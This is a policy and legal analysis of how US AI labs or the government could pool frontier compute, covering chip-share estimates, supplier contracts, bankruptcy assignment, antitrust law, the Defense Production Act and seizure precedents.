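The amount of compute in a pool depends on whose chips it can draw on. The estimates below are for the end of 2025, the latest date with comparable figures. The labs' shares are out of about 16 million H100-equivalents in operation, while the providers' shares are out of about 20 million sold.

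| Whose compute is pooled | H100-equivalents | Share of world | Left outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic | 2.9 million | 18% | 82% |
| All five labs | 6.2 million | 38% | 62% |
| Main providers of OpenAI and Anthropic: Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle and CoreWeave | About 12.8 million | 64% | 36% |
| The same providers, plus Meta and SpaceX | About 15.6 million | 78% | 22% |

(The figures for CoreWeave and SpaceX cover only chips in operation, so the two provider totals may be slightly low.)

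Lending would capture much less than the labs' full share, because the labs need most of their chips for their own research and customers. If all five labs lent a fifth of their compute, the project would have 1.2 million H100-equivalents, or 8% of the world's working compute. This is about as much as Anthropic used. If only OpenAI and Anthropic lent a fifth, the project would have about 590,000, slightly less than SpaceXAI.

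Transferring contracts could bring in up to 18%, nearly all of it from OpenAI and Anthropic. Google DeepMind has no lease on Google's TPUs to transfer, so Google itself would have to contract with the pool or lend it the chips. A transfer would also bring in the labs' claims to future capacity, which these shares don't include.

Direct contracting could in principle reach the providers' whole fleets. If their share of working chips matches their 78% share of chips sold, they had about 12.5 million H100-equivalents running. The five labs already used 6.2 million, so the providers could at most about double the pool. Doubling it would mean taking chips from search, advertising and cloud customers, and many of the cloud customers have contracts too, so the body would probably get mostly new capacity.

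A government could reach more compute within its borders, but it could not reach compute abroad as easily. The United States had almost three-quarters of the world's compute in May 2025, according to *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026). If that share held until the end of 2025, the country then had about 12 million working H100-equivalents. A project with half of the world's compute, like OpenBrain after the merger, would need 8 million, or two-thirds of the US total.

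If the purpose of pooling is to slow a race, the compute outside the pool also matters. A pool of all five labs would have had more than five times the 1.16 million H100-equivalents that Chinese companies officially owned. If the highest estimate of smuggled chips is right, it would have had only about twice as much compute as China. A pool of only OpenAI and Anthropic would in that case have had barely more than China, though Chinese companies divide their chips among many separate projects.

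If Google had handed over all the compute DeepMind used, it would still have had more running than OpenAI. It would have kept about 1.8 million H100-equivalents by the September 2026 estimates, or more than 2 million by Epoch AI's rougher figures from May. Some of those chips served Anthropic and other cloud customers, but Google could have used others to train a competing model. An agreement to slow down would therefore have to bind Google as well as DeepMind.

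A pool of just OpenAI and Anthropic could soon capture much more compute. In May 2026, Epoch AI cited outside forecasts that each would have 5–6 gigawatts by the end of the year. If compute grows at the rates in Epoch AI's illustration, the two labs would have about a third of the world's compute by the end of 2027, almost as large a share as all five had at the end of 2025.

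## What would labs need in order to pool compute by agreement?

A lab that wants to pool rented chips needs its suppliers' consent and has to comply with competition law. Even if Google agreed to serve a joint body in place of Anthropic, Anthropic's customers could still sue over the agreement between the labs. An antitrust exemption wouldn't oblige Google to accept the joint body as a customer.

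### Transferring one contract

A company assigns a contract when it transfers its rights under the contract to someone else. US law usually allows this unless the contract restricts it, but the original customer still has to pay if the new one doesn't. To end that liability, the original customer needs a novation, in which the supplier accepts the new customer and releases the original one.

Suppose a lab has promised a supplier $10 billion a year for five years and hands the contract to a joint body that runs out of money after two years. The lab still owes the remaining $30 billion if it only assigned the contract, but if the supplier agreed to a novation, which releases the lab, the supplier bears the loss. Suppliers would be reluctant to release a lab in favour of a body with no income. Kahn points out that even Anthropic's income is less secure than its obligations, since its customers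 can leave at any time.

The best public example of a lab's transfer rights is CoreWeave's May 2025 contract with OpenAI. Neither company may assign the contract, "whether by operation of law or otherwise", without the other's written consent, which the other can't unreasonably withhold. CoreWeave could probably refuse a transfer to a joint body that might not be able to pay, but it would have more trouble refusing if the body's members guaranteed the payments.

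OpenAI doesn't need consent to transfer the whole contract to an affiliate, or to transfer it as part of a merger, an acquisition, a reorganisation or a sale of nearly all its assets. An affiliate is a company that controls OpenAI, that OpenAI controls, or that has the same controlling owner, where control means more than 50% of the votes. A joint body would qualify if OpenAI held 51% of its votes, but not if OpenAI and Anthropic each held half. Only one lab can have a majority, so even if Anthropic's contract had an identical clause, Anthropic would need its supplier's consent to transfer that contract to a body that OpenAI controlled.

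The published text seems to let OpenAI move the contract to a subsidiary and later sell half of that subsidiary to Anthropic. But a court might treat the two steps as a single transfer, and the sentence after the exceptions, which CoreWeave blacked out, may narrow them. CoreWeave also blacked out how long each side has to fix a breach and what OpenAI would owe if CoreWeave ended the contract over unpaid bills. US securities rules allow a company to hide terms that it treats as confidential and considers immaterial to investors, but the hidden sentence after the exceptions could still determine whether OpenAI can join a pool.

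A change-of-control clause gives one party rights if the other gets a new owner. The published clause in this contract protects OpenAI, the customer: "Customer's consent to any change of Control shall not be unreasonably withheld". OpenAI would presumably want a say if a rival tried to buy CoreWeave. The published text gives CoreWeave no matching right if someone buys OpenAI.

Labs could need their suppliers' permission even to plan a pool. The terms of OpenAI's orders from CoreWeave are confidential, so OpenAI would need CoreWeave's consent to show Anthropic the unpublished prices and quantities. Each lab would have to get this consent from its own suppliers before the other labs could tell what it was offering.

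Other contracts could be stricter. Anthropic's cloud contracts aren't public, and Rijo found that the chip lease it filed is partly blacked out. Cerebras's *Risk Factors* (2026), part of the chip company's prospectus, discloses that its contract with OpenAI restricts it from "supporting, collaborating with, and/or selling certain products and services to certain named competitors". Cerebras doesn't name them there, but if Anthropic is one, OpenAI might have to waive the restriction before Cerebras could serve a pool that included both labs.

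### Who else has to agree?

A supplier may have promised its lenders that a particular customer will keep paying. A CoreWeave loan agreement reproduced by Boardroom Alpha shows that part of OpenAI's first CoreWeave contract, from March 2025, now belongs to a co-borrower on the loan. OpenAI would have to deal with that company to transfer this part of its capacity. It would probably also need the lenders' approval, because lenders often forbid borrowers to change such contracts without it.

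More parties are involved at Lake Mariner, where Anthropic leases TPUs in a building that Fluidstack rents. The last column of the table is an inference from what each party has at stake.

| Party | Stake | What it would probably ask for |
|---|---|---|
| AI XPV Platform | Owns the TPUs | The same rent for the rest of the five years |
| Its lenders | Have committed $34.5 billion | A tenant as creditworthy as Anthropic |
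| Broadcom | Supports $30 billion of that debt | No increase in its own risk |
| Fluidstack | Rents the building and operates the site | Payment for space and services |
| Google | Backs Fluidstack's rent | Evidence that Fluidstack can still pay |
| TeraWulf's project company and its lenders | Own and finance the building | A reliable tenant and guarantor |

According to Epoch AI, Broadcom doesn't support $4.5 billion of the loans. The lenders of that money would probably be the hardest to satisfy, because they would depend on the new body's ability to pay.

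TeraWulf's *Form of Recognition Agreement* (2025) sets out the guarantor's rights for one of its leases to Fluidstack at the site. The landlord, Fluidstack and Google signed it in August 2025. None of them can assign it "without the prior written consent of the other parties", who can't unreasonably withhold or delay that consent.

If Fluidstack becomes insolvent or defaults on rent, Google has 30 days to check the facts and choose a response. It can pay the overdue rent and take over the lease. It can instead pay a termination fee, but only if the lease is more than six years old or the installed equipment can use less than half of the planned power. After a missed payment, Google can also keep paying the rent and postpone the choice. Paying the fee would give Google a share of the landlord company equal to the fee divided by the site's development cost. For example, a $600 million fee on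 a $1 billion site would give it 60%. The filed copy omits the lease and the fee schedule, so the actual percentage isn't public.

Google's takeover of the lease could also affect a pool that used the site. Google must offer Fluidstack customers that need at least 200 megawatts a transition period on commercially reasonable terms. The transition lasts 12 months, or until the lease's initial term ends if that is sooner. If Anthropic qualifies, the agreement would secure its place at the site, and any pooled work it ran there, for a year at most.

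A pool could still use the agreement as a model. The parties agreed on the form of a novation in advance. Once Google chooses to take over, they have 15 days to sign it, after which it takes effect even if someone hasn't signed. Labs could ask for the same terms in new supply contracts, with a joint body as the approved replacement. Law Insider's *Recognition Agreement* (2025) reproduces another agreement between Google, Fluidstack and a landlord, for one of the developer Cipher's sites, so suppliers are willing to use this kind of arrangement more than once.

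### Ways to avoid a transfer

A lab could keep its contract and run the pool's work itself. OpenAI's contract with CoreWeave, for example, allows it to use CoreWeave's servers "solely for the business operations of Customer and its Affiliates", which include providing services to OpenAI's customers. OpenAI may not "rent, copy, lease, resell or otherwise distribute any part of the Services" to outsiders without CoreWeave's agreement.

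OpenAI could therefore probably train a model for a joint project and share the results, or sell the project a training service. Letting Anthropic's engineers use a block of servers as they liked would look much more like resale. Between those cases, OpenAI might bring in outside researchers to help with its own work, since the contract allows it to use agents and consultants.

CoreWeave's contract with Meta defines the customer as Meta and its affiliates. That would make it easier for Meta to share the capacity with a body it controlled, but an equal partnership might not count as an affiliate.

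SpaceX has more freedom because it supplies compute itself, and already does so for Anthropic. It could probably rent chips to a pool without asking a cloud company, though its lenders and outside investors in the data centres might have to agree.

A second possibility is to buy the whole lab. The lab would keep its contracts under its new owner, so they may not need to be transferred. If they do, CoreWeave's contract with OpenAI allows a transfer in an acquisition. Other suppliers' contracts may have change-of-control clauses that let the supplier end the contract.

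Buying a frontier lab would be difficult. Microsoft's valuation of its stake in October 2025 implied that OpenAI was worth $500 billion. A merger paid for in shares would avoid the need to raise that much cash, but the people who control the labs would still have to agree. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI provides for a nonprofit to keep control of the company. A buyer of Anthropic would need the support of its founders, who hold 50.1% of the vote, and of its board, where the company's trust elects the majority. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against its public purpose. This could help them justify a merger that would improve safety but pay shareholders less.

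Finally, the supplier could end the lab's contract and sign a new one with the pool. This avoids arguments about what the old contract allows, but the supplier can demand a higher price for its cooperation. SpaceX's capacity would be the easiest to move this way, because Anthropic can give 90 days' notice from early 2027. Ending OpenAI's contract with Cerebras could require Cerebras to repay a $1 billion loan from OpenAI immediately, so the new agreement would have to cover the loan too.

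| Route | Whose agreement it needs | Who owes the minimum payments | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing without a transfer | Possibly nobody's, if the lab runs the work | The lab | Limits on use and resale |
| Buying the lab | Its board and controlling shareholders | The lab, under its new owner | Price and merger law |
| Replacing the contract | The supplier, and often its lenders | Whoever signs the new contract | The supplier can raise its price |

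Replacing the contract is the only one of these routes that could reduce the lab's minimum payments. OpenAI's contract with CoreWeave contains a formula that labs could copy. If CoreWeave ends the contract because OpenAI broke it, CoreWeave must use its best efforts to find another use for the servers, and it subtracts the income from what OpenAI owes. Suppose Anthropic gave up chips for which it owed Google $10 billion, and the pool rented them for $8 billion. Under that formula, Anthropic would owe $2 billion. Google isn't known to have agreed to anything like this.

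### Can bankruptcy override a ban on assignment?

Section 365 of the US Bankruptcy Code often allows a bankrupt company to transfer a contract to a new customer even if the contract forbids it. The company must pay what it owes under the contract, or show that it soon will, and give adequate assurance that the new customer will perform. After the transfer, the company isn't liable for the new customer's breaches.

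CoreWeave's contract with OpenAI lets CoreWeave terminate it if OpenAI "becomes the subject of a petition in bankruptcy", but the bankruptcy code makes most such clauses unenforceable. If OpenAI went bankrupt, a pool that could pay might be able to take over the servers OpenAI rents from CoreWeave, even if CoreWeave objected.

The rule doesn't cover contracts that can't be transferred without consent under other laws, and courts have put many patent and copyright licences in this group. Google could argue that its cloud contract includes such licences for the software that runs its TPUs. The rule also excludes loans and promises to buy the bankrupt company's shares. A pool could therefore take over Anthropic's chip lease but not its right to pay the rent with Broadcom's notes, and it couldn't claim the further investment that Google has conditionally promised.

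A pool would also have to take on each contract in full, including its minimum payments. Meta or Microsoft might outbid the pool, because the bankrupt lab would have to seek a good price for its creditors.

Healthy labs can't simply file for bankruptcy to get around their suppliers. In January 2023 a federal appeals court ordered a lower court to dismiss a bankruptcy case that Johnson & Johnson had arranged for a subsidiary facing talcum powder lawsuits, because the subsidiary wasn't in financial distress. Section 365 is therefore mainly useful for rescuing a failed lab's compute. It can also hurt a lab whose supplier fails, since a bankrupt neocloud could abandon an unprofitable contract and leave the lab with a claim for damages.

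### When does competition law allow a pool?

Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as price fixing, as illegal without examining their effects. They judge most genuine joint ventures by the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against benefits such as a product that no member could have made alone.

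A pool that trained a shared model for safety research would have a good case under this rule, as long as its members remained free to compete outside it. A pool whose members promised to stop training their own models would be much riskier, because a court could see the promise as a plain agreement to limit output. Members would also have to be careful about what they told each other. To plan a pool, they need to know how much compute each can offer, but that information could reveal when a rival's next model is coming.

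A safety motive may not protect a pooling agreement from antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), a professional body had banned its members from bidding against each other on price, arguing that cheap work would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this defence because it assumed that competition itself was unreasonable. A lab could still argue that sharing compute produces better safety research, a benefit courts can weigh under the rule of reason, but it would have a harder time arguing that the public is safer when labs compete less.

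Section 7 of the Clayton Act prohibits acquisitions that may substantially lessen competition. It covers assets as well as shares, so it could apply to the purchase of a lab and possibly to a large transfer of exclusive rights to chips. Under the government's 2023 merger guidelines, regulators measure market concentration by squaring each company's percentage share and adding the results. They presume harm if a merger raises the total by more than 100 and leaves it above 1,800.

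Compute isn't the market that a court would normally use to judge a merger of labs, but it gives a sense of scale. Based on how much compute the five large US labs used at the end of 2025, OpenAI had 28.3% of their combined total and Anthropic 19.3%. The index for the five labs was about 2,200. Merging OpenAI and Anthropic would raise it by:

2 × 28.3 × 19.3 ≈ 1,090

The new total would be about 3,300, far above the threshold. Including Chinese and smaller labs would lower both figures, but such a merger would still almost certainly attract an investigation.

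The companies would also have to notify the government before closing a large acquisition or forming some kinds of joint company. The basic threshold for such deals was $133.9 million in 2026, which is small by the labs' standards. After filing, the companies must usually wait 30 days, or longer if the authorities ask for more information. Ordinary deals to rent computing power don't normally require a filing.

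The National Cooperative Research and Production Act can give research and production ventures partial protection from antitrust suits. Courts must judge these ventures under the rule of reason, which means weighing their effects on competition instead of treating them as automatically illegal. If the members notify the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days of signing, anyone who successfully sues over the disclosed activities can recover only actual damages, instead of the usual triple amount, plus legal costs.

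This protection suits a pool for joint research. But the act doesn't cover most promises to limit a member's other research, unless they are needed to protect secrets shared with the venture. If OpenAI and Anthropic registered a pool and also agreed to stop training separately, the act would probably not cover their agreement to stop.

### The lawsuit over a slowdown

On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in northern California over an alleged agreement to slow AI development. They want to represent other US subscribers, and they argue that a coordinated slowdown would make subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

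The complaint focuses on 12 September, when Dario Amodei published an essay calling for the industry to slow down together. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis replied that day that they agreed. The plaintiffs also cite a July statement by senior employees of several labs, which described the competitive pressure not to slow down alone and asked governments to support a global effort. The plaintiffs do not object to each company slowing down by itself or to the companies asking the government for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

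The plaintiffs may struggle to show that public statements amounted to an agreement. The Supreme Court held in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) that alleging parallel behaviour alone isn't enough for a case to proceed. Labs that pooled compute would have signed an agreement, so a case against them would depend on how it affected competition.

### Do the labs need a waiver?

In his essay, Amodei asked for a narrow antitrust waiver and wrote that it would help if the government mediated talks between labs "or at least" enabled them, Huamani reports. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies approached Congress and regulators about a broader exemption for a coordinated slowdown. A waiver for safety talks would not necessarily protect a compute pool, and it would certainly not protect every limit that the pool's members might want to place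 on each other.

Some senators tried to add an AI antitrust exemption to the annual defence bill (Gold 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). The administration dismissed the companies' request for an exemption as an attempt to keep competitors out. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson questioned the sincerity of companies that wanted both more regulation and permission to agree on limits (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

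The critics have a point, because an exemption could shield the largest labs from smaller competitors and let them coordinate on matters unrelated to safety. But fear of lawsuits can also prevent useful cooperation. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) includes resource pooling among the measures that antitrust risk may deter even when they are clearly beneficial. The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller is more optimistic, and argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves labs more room for joint safety work than the argument over a waiver suggests.

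Most of the experts who answered the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed a formal exemption, but many wanted guidance from regulators, and at least one was open to an exemption. The Chamber, a business lobby group, asked its panel in November how the law should treat rivals who agree that safety requires slowing or coordinating the release of new capabilities. One expert warned that industries had often used safety to justify anticompetitive standards. Another, citing the engineers' case, doubted that agencies could lawfully weigh safety against lost competition.

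The Chamber published the answers anonymously and didn't say how many people responded, so the survey is more useful for its arguments than as a measure of the profession's opinion. It also didn't cover shared compute. The experts' objections apply most strongly to a pool that limits its members' own training. A research pool without such limits looks more like the joint ventures that courts already know how to assess.

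Several respondents suggested a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it currently intends to challenge a plan. The labs could describe their pool, including who could join and what information they would exchange, and ask for a letter before moving any chips. But a favourable letter wouldn't stop subscribers from suing. There is also little general guidance at the moment. In December 2024, the antitrust agencies withdrew the guidelines on collaboration between competitors that they had issued in 2000. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) reported in July that the agencies were working on an update.

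### Voluntary agreements under the Defense Production Act

Section 708 of the Defense Production Act could give a pool stronger protection without a new law. It allows the government to sponsor voluntary agreements between companies when conditions may pose a direct threat to national defence or to preparedness programmes. Companies that act within an approved agreement have a defence against antitrust suits and prosecutions.

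The government has to supervise the process. The sponsoring agency announces meetings and normally opens them to interested parties, and officials take part in developing the agreement. The attorney general, after consulting the FTC's chair, must find that no agreement less harmful to competition could reasonably achieve the same purpose. An agreement lasts up to five years, and the government can renew it. Companies can still face lawsuits. To use the agreement as a defence, they have to prove that they stayed within it, and the defence fails if they acted in order to break antitrust law.

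Shipping companies use section 708 to coordinate transport for the US military. Under the Voluntary Intermodal Sealift Agreement, they commit part of their fleets for emergencies and get priority for carrying military cargo in peacetime. Labs and cloud companies could make a similar agreement, deciding in advance which chips they would contribute and at what price. The suppliers' lenders could then consent before anyone needed the chips.

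Section 708 also gives a company a defence to a breach-of-contract claim if the breach resulted mainly from carrying out an approved agreement during an emergency, though the company must still limit the damage. OpenAI might be able to use this defence if it lent CoreWeave's servers to the pool in breach of the resale ban. But the defence wouldn't give the pool a right to the servers or require CoreWeave to accept the pool as a customer.

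An agreement to build a national AI project would fit the section fairly well, because the law refers to preparedness and expanding productive capacity. An agreement to train fewer models would be harder to justify, although the government might argue that uncontrolled AI threatened national defence. Either agreement would need a sponsor in the administration, which has rejected the companies' request for an exemption. The administration might be more willing to support a pool if it directed the research.

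## What could the US government compel suppliers to do?

The US government can support a pool that labs want to join, but it also has powers over compute that it can use without anyone's agreement. The main one comes from the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president put national defence contracts ahead of a company's other business. The government could probably use the act to get a large block of chips for a project of its choice. Taking a cloud company's whole fleet of chips would be much harder, and the act no longer lets the government seize property.

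### An act that keeps expiring

Most of the act is temporary. Congress has renewed it at least 53 times, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense, and has let it lapse at least twice in the past 40 years, most recently in October and November 2025. The annual defence bill then extended it to 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026).

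The latest extension of the Defense Production Act runs only to 11 December 2026. It is in a stopgap spending bill, the August text of which appears in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026). GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reports that the bill became law in early September after passing the Senate 90–6 and the House 370–48. A separate House bill would renew the act for five years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026).

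If Congress missed the December deadline, the president would lose the act's power to issue new priority orders. Four provisions never expire, including section 708, on voluntary agreements, and section 707, which protects companies that obey orders under the act (Congressional Research Service, *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, 2025). The government could also use older defence laws, as the first President Bush did during the lapse of 1990–91 to keep prioritising military orders for the Gulf War.

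President Trump has used the Defense Production Act several times in 2026. In June he invoked it for munitions, which allowed the Pentagon to arrange voluntary agreements with manufacturers (Reuters, *Trump invokes Defense Production Act for munitions, supply chains* (2026)). In October he determined that shortfalls in energy production threatened national defence (Jeyaretnam, *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Boost Oil Production* (2026)). Neither action concerned AI chips, but they suggest that this administration is willing to read "national defence" broadly.

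### How a rated order works

A rated order is a contract that a supplier must accept and fill ahead of its unrated ones. The Commerce Department runs the rating system for industrial goods. Each rated order is either DX or DO, and DX orders come first.

The supplier normally has two or three weeks to accept or reject the order. It can't charge more than it charges other customers for the same thing. It must also place rated orders with its own suppliers for whatever it needs, so the priority extends down the supply chain. If Oracle received a rated order for computing and needed more GPUs to fill it, Nvidia would have to put Oracle's purchase first.

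Suppose the Pentagon orders Amazon to let it use 200,000 accelerators for 100 days, and Amazon has 50,000 to spare. Amazon would have to take the other 150,000 from its customers or its own products. The order doesn't determine who loses them, so Amazon could take them from Anthropic, from hundreds of smaller customers or from its own AI research. It would presumably start wherever the cuts would hurt its business least.

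The government can issue a rated order only for a contract that it considers necessary or appropriate to promote the national defence. The act's definition of national defence covers military and energy production, homeland security, space, and the protection of critical infrastructure. A project to build AI for the armed forces would qualify, and one to protect power grids from hackers probably would too. A project whose only purpose was to keep chips idle would fit less well, because the government has to use a rated order to buy something.

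The Defense Production Act covers "materials, services, and facilities". Chips are materials, because the definition includes components and finished products, and data centres are facilities. The act doesn't mention cloud computing, but it defines services to include any effort needed for a national defence programme, which seems broad enough to cover it. No court has ruled on this. President Biden relied on the act in 2023 when he required companies to report large training runs, but he used its power to collect information and didn't require suppliers to prioritise any order.

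A supplier can reject a rated order for something it produces only for its own use and hasn't sold in the past two years. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle sell computing, so this exception wouldn't help them. SpaceX could have tried to claim it for Colossus before it began renting the chips to Anthropic in May 2026. Meta probably had the best case at the end of 2025, when it used nearly all its chips itself.

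The customer can be a private company. In January 2001, during California's energy crisis, Presidents Clinton and Bush used the act to make gas companies keep selling to Pacific Gas and Electric, a utility close to bankruptcy. The orders lasted less than three weeks. An administration could try to do the same for an AI lab or a joint project, if it could explain why the nation's defence depended on that customer.

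Somebody still has to pay. OpenAI and Anthropic used about 2.93 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. At $2 an hour each, renting that much compute for a year would cost:

2.93 million × $2 × 8,760 hours ≈ $51 billion

An agency can't commit money that Congress hasn't provided, so a project of this size would need either a large appropriation or private members who kept paying their own bills.

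### When the government can allocate compute

Title I of the act also lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities. An allocation can go further than a rated order because it doesn't have to start from a particular purchase. Under Commerce's rules it can take three forms:

- a set-aside, which makes a supplier reserve capacity for rated orders that haven't arrived yet;
- a directive, which makes a company do something or stop doing it;
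- an allotment, which caps how much of a resource may go to a particular use.

A set-aside could reserve a fifth of each cloud company's new accelerators for a compute pool. An allotment could limit how many chips anyone used for large training runs outside the pool. This is the closest current law comes to letting the government slow down a lab through its suppliers.

Allocations face stricter conditions than rated orders. Commerce's rules allow them only when rated orders can't meet the need or would cause severe and prolonged disruption to the economy. Before the government can control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the president must also find that the material is scarce and essential to national defence, and that the defence need can't be met otherwise without appreciable hardship to civilians.

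The government has rarely used the power since the Korean War. From April 2020 to June 2021, the Federal Emergency Management Agency used it to restrict exports of certain masks and gloves. Limiting exports of a few products is a much narrower use of the power than deciding who may use the country's AI chips.

### Who bears the loss when a supplier obeys?

If Amazon took chips from Anthropic to fill a rated order, Anthropic could not recover damages from Amazon. Section 707 of the act protects a company from liability for anything that results directly or indirectly from obeying an order under the act, even if a court later finds the order invalid.

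The protection has covered informal pressure too. During the Vietnam War, McDonnell Douglas delivered about 90 airliners late to Eastern Air Lines, partly because officials had asked its suppliers to put military work first. A jury awarded Eastern about $24.5 million. In 1976 a federal appeals court reversed the award, holding that the act could protect a supplier that followed the government's informal requests. A cloud company that favoured a national project at an official's request, without a formal order, could therefore argue that it was protected.

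But section 707 only gives a company a defence against its customers. It doesn't oblige the government to cover the company's losses. In *Hercules v. United States* (1996), the Supreme Court refused to make the government reimburse two chemical companies that had made Agent Orange for it under the act and later paid to settle veterans' claims.

Section 707 also doesn't settle whether the displaced lab must keep paying. Anthropic owes Google a minimum sum whether or not it uses the capacity, but it would be strange if Google could charge for chips it had given to someone else. The contract's adjustments and exceptions may cover this case. OpenAI's contract with CoreWeave is clearer, since OpenAI generally doesn't pay for time lost when a regulator orders a suspension.

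### Could the act be used to redirect a whole fleet?

A president who wanted to carry out the forced merger in *AI 2027* would have to direct the orders at Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, not at the trailing labs. Orders under the act would only determine whose work comes first, and wouldn't transfer ownership of the chips.

The first argument for such an order is the act's text, which lets the president allocate facilities "to such extent as he shall deem necessary". There is also a precedent from 1951, when the Truman administration used the act to allocate the country's steel, copper and aluminium among military and civilian users. Manufacturers across the economy had to work within their allotments. Congress has renewed the core of this power many times since, and courts usually defer to the president on what national defence requires.

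Opponents would reply that the law has changed since 1951. In 1953, as the Korean War was ending, Congress added the limit on controlling civilian markets and let the act's power to requisition property expire. An order that took all of Oracle's servers indefinitely would do most of what a requisition does, so a court might conclude that the president was using one power to replace another that Congress had let expire.

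The opponents could also cite the "major questions" doctrine, under which the Supreme Court expects clear permission from Congress before the executive branch claims a power of vast economic importance. Control of the AI industry's hardware would surely be such a power.

The government could also argue that the limit on civilian markets doesn't apply to computing sold by the hour. The limit refers to a "material", which describes chips, but computing sold by the hour looks more like a service. On that reading, the government could allocate it without the president's findings. A court might not accept this, since the act counts services that are ancillary to a material as part of that material.

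A court's decision would probably depend on the size and length of the order. It would probably uphold an order to supply a defined block of capacity for a few months, at a fair price, for a stated defence project. It would be much less likely to uphold one that moved a company's whole fleet to a rival with no end date. The more limited order could still be very useful to a pool, because a large training run may need only 100 days.

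Congress may settle part of this argument. An amendment published by the House Rules Committee (2026) would limit government control of the general distribution of a material to one year, with one extension of up to 180 days if the president told Congress it was essential. An allocation of chips could then last about 18 months at most, long enough for several training runs but not for a permanent national project.

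### Seizing data centres

An older law still allows the government to seize plants in narrow circumstances. Under section 18 of the Selective Service Act of 1948, the president can order articles or materials that Congress has authorised exclusively for the armed forces or the Atomic Energy Commission, whose weapons work now belongs to the Department of Energy. If a company refuses to give the order precedence, fails to deliver on time or won't sell at a reasonable price, the government can take possession of its plant and run it, but must pay fair compensation.

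Section 18 is a poor fit for compute. It covers "articles or materials", so the government would have to argue that a data centre is a plant that produces them. A model trained for the military might count as an article, but an hour of chip time looks like a service. A joint project that also served civilian science or the labs' paying customers wouldn't be exclusively for the armed forces.

The larger obstacle is that the government can use this power only if a supplier refuses or fails to fill an order. If the Pentagon placed a proper order with Microsoft and Microsoft filled it, the government would have no grounds for taking the data centre. The law is therefore more useful as a threat to make suppliers accept orders than as a way to gather whole fleets of data centres.

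President Truman tried to seize an industry without following either law. In April 1952, during the Korean War, he ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The companies' presidents were to keep running the mills for the government. The companies sued, and in June the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against Truman in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer*.

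Justice Hugo Black wrote for the majority that the president's power to seize the mills had to come from the Constitution or an act of Congress, and he found it in neither. At the time, the Selective Service Act and the Defense Production Act both allowed some seizures. The government admitted it hadn't met their conditions, and it called one of their procedures too slow for the crisis.

Judges now rely mostly on Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion. He argued that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised an action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the action goes against what Congress wants. He put the steel seizure in the weakest group because in 1947 Congress had considered giving presidents a general power to seize plants in labour disputes and decided against it.

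In one respect, a president who seized data centres today would have a weaker case than Truman did in 1952, when the Defense Production Act still contained a power to requisition property. That power expired in 1953, which would help the companies argue that Congress had considered it and chosen not to keep it.

### Emergency economic powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 is faster to use. The president declares an emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes wholly or largely from abroad, and can then block or regulate transactions in which a foreign country or person has an interest.

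This could keep a Chinese company from renting American chips. It could also freeze a foreign investor's stake in a data centre, such as the one Singapore's GIC holds in Anthropic's partner platform. But freezing property doesn't give the government the right to use it. The president can take title to property under the act only during armed hostilities or after an attack on the United States, and only from foreign owners who were involved. The act would therefore provide almost no basis for an order giving Amazon's chips to a national project.

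The Supreme Court has also limited presidents' use of the act. In February 2026 it held in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that the power to regulate imports in an emergency didn't include a power to impose tariffs. If "regulate" doesn't cover taxing imports, it is unlikely to cover running a domestic data centre.

### A new statute, with the railways as a model

Congress could give the president the missing power. The clearest precedent is the federal takeover of the railways in the First World War, when the competing companies' lines had become so congested that military supplies were stuck in freight cars on the way to the ports.

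A law of August 1916 allowed the president to take control of transport systems in wartime. President Wilson used it to take over the railroads at the end of December 1917 and put the treasury secretary, William McAdoo, in charge. McAdoo's Railroad Administration ran them as one system, sending traffic by the most useful route even if another company had sold the ticket. The owners kept their title to the tracks and trains.

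In March 1918 Congress passed a second law that set the owners' compensation. It entitled each company to an annual payment based on its average operating income over the three years to June 1917. The law also limited how long federal control could last after the war, and the government returned the railways on 1 March 1920. Federal control cost the Treasury more than $1 billion beyond what the railways earned.

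A similar law for compute could leave the chips with their owners and put one administrator in charge of what they run. The payment formula would need to change, because railways were a mature business and AI compute is growing several-fold a year. Suppose a neocloud had operating income of $1 billion, $3 billion and $9 billion in the three years before a takeover:

($1 billion + $3 billion + $9 billion) ÷ 3 ≈ $4.3 billion

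The railway formula would pay the company less than half of its latest year's income. It might be unable to repay its lenders, and it would almost certainly sue for more. Congress would also have to decide what happened to customers such as Anthropic and OpenAI, which rent computing power, because the formula compensates only owners.

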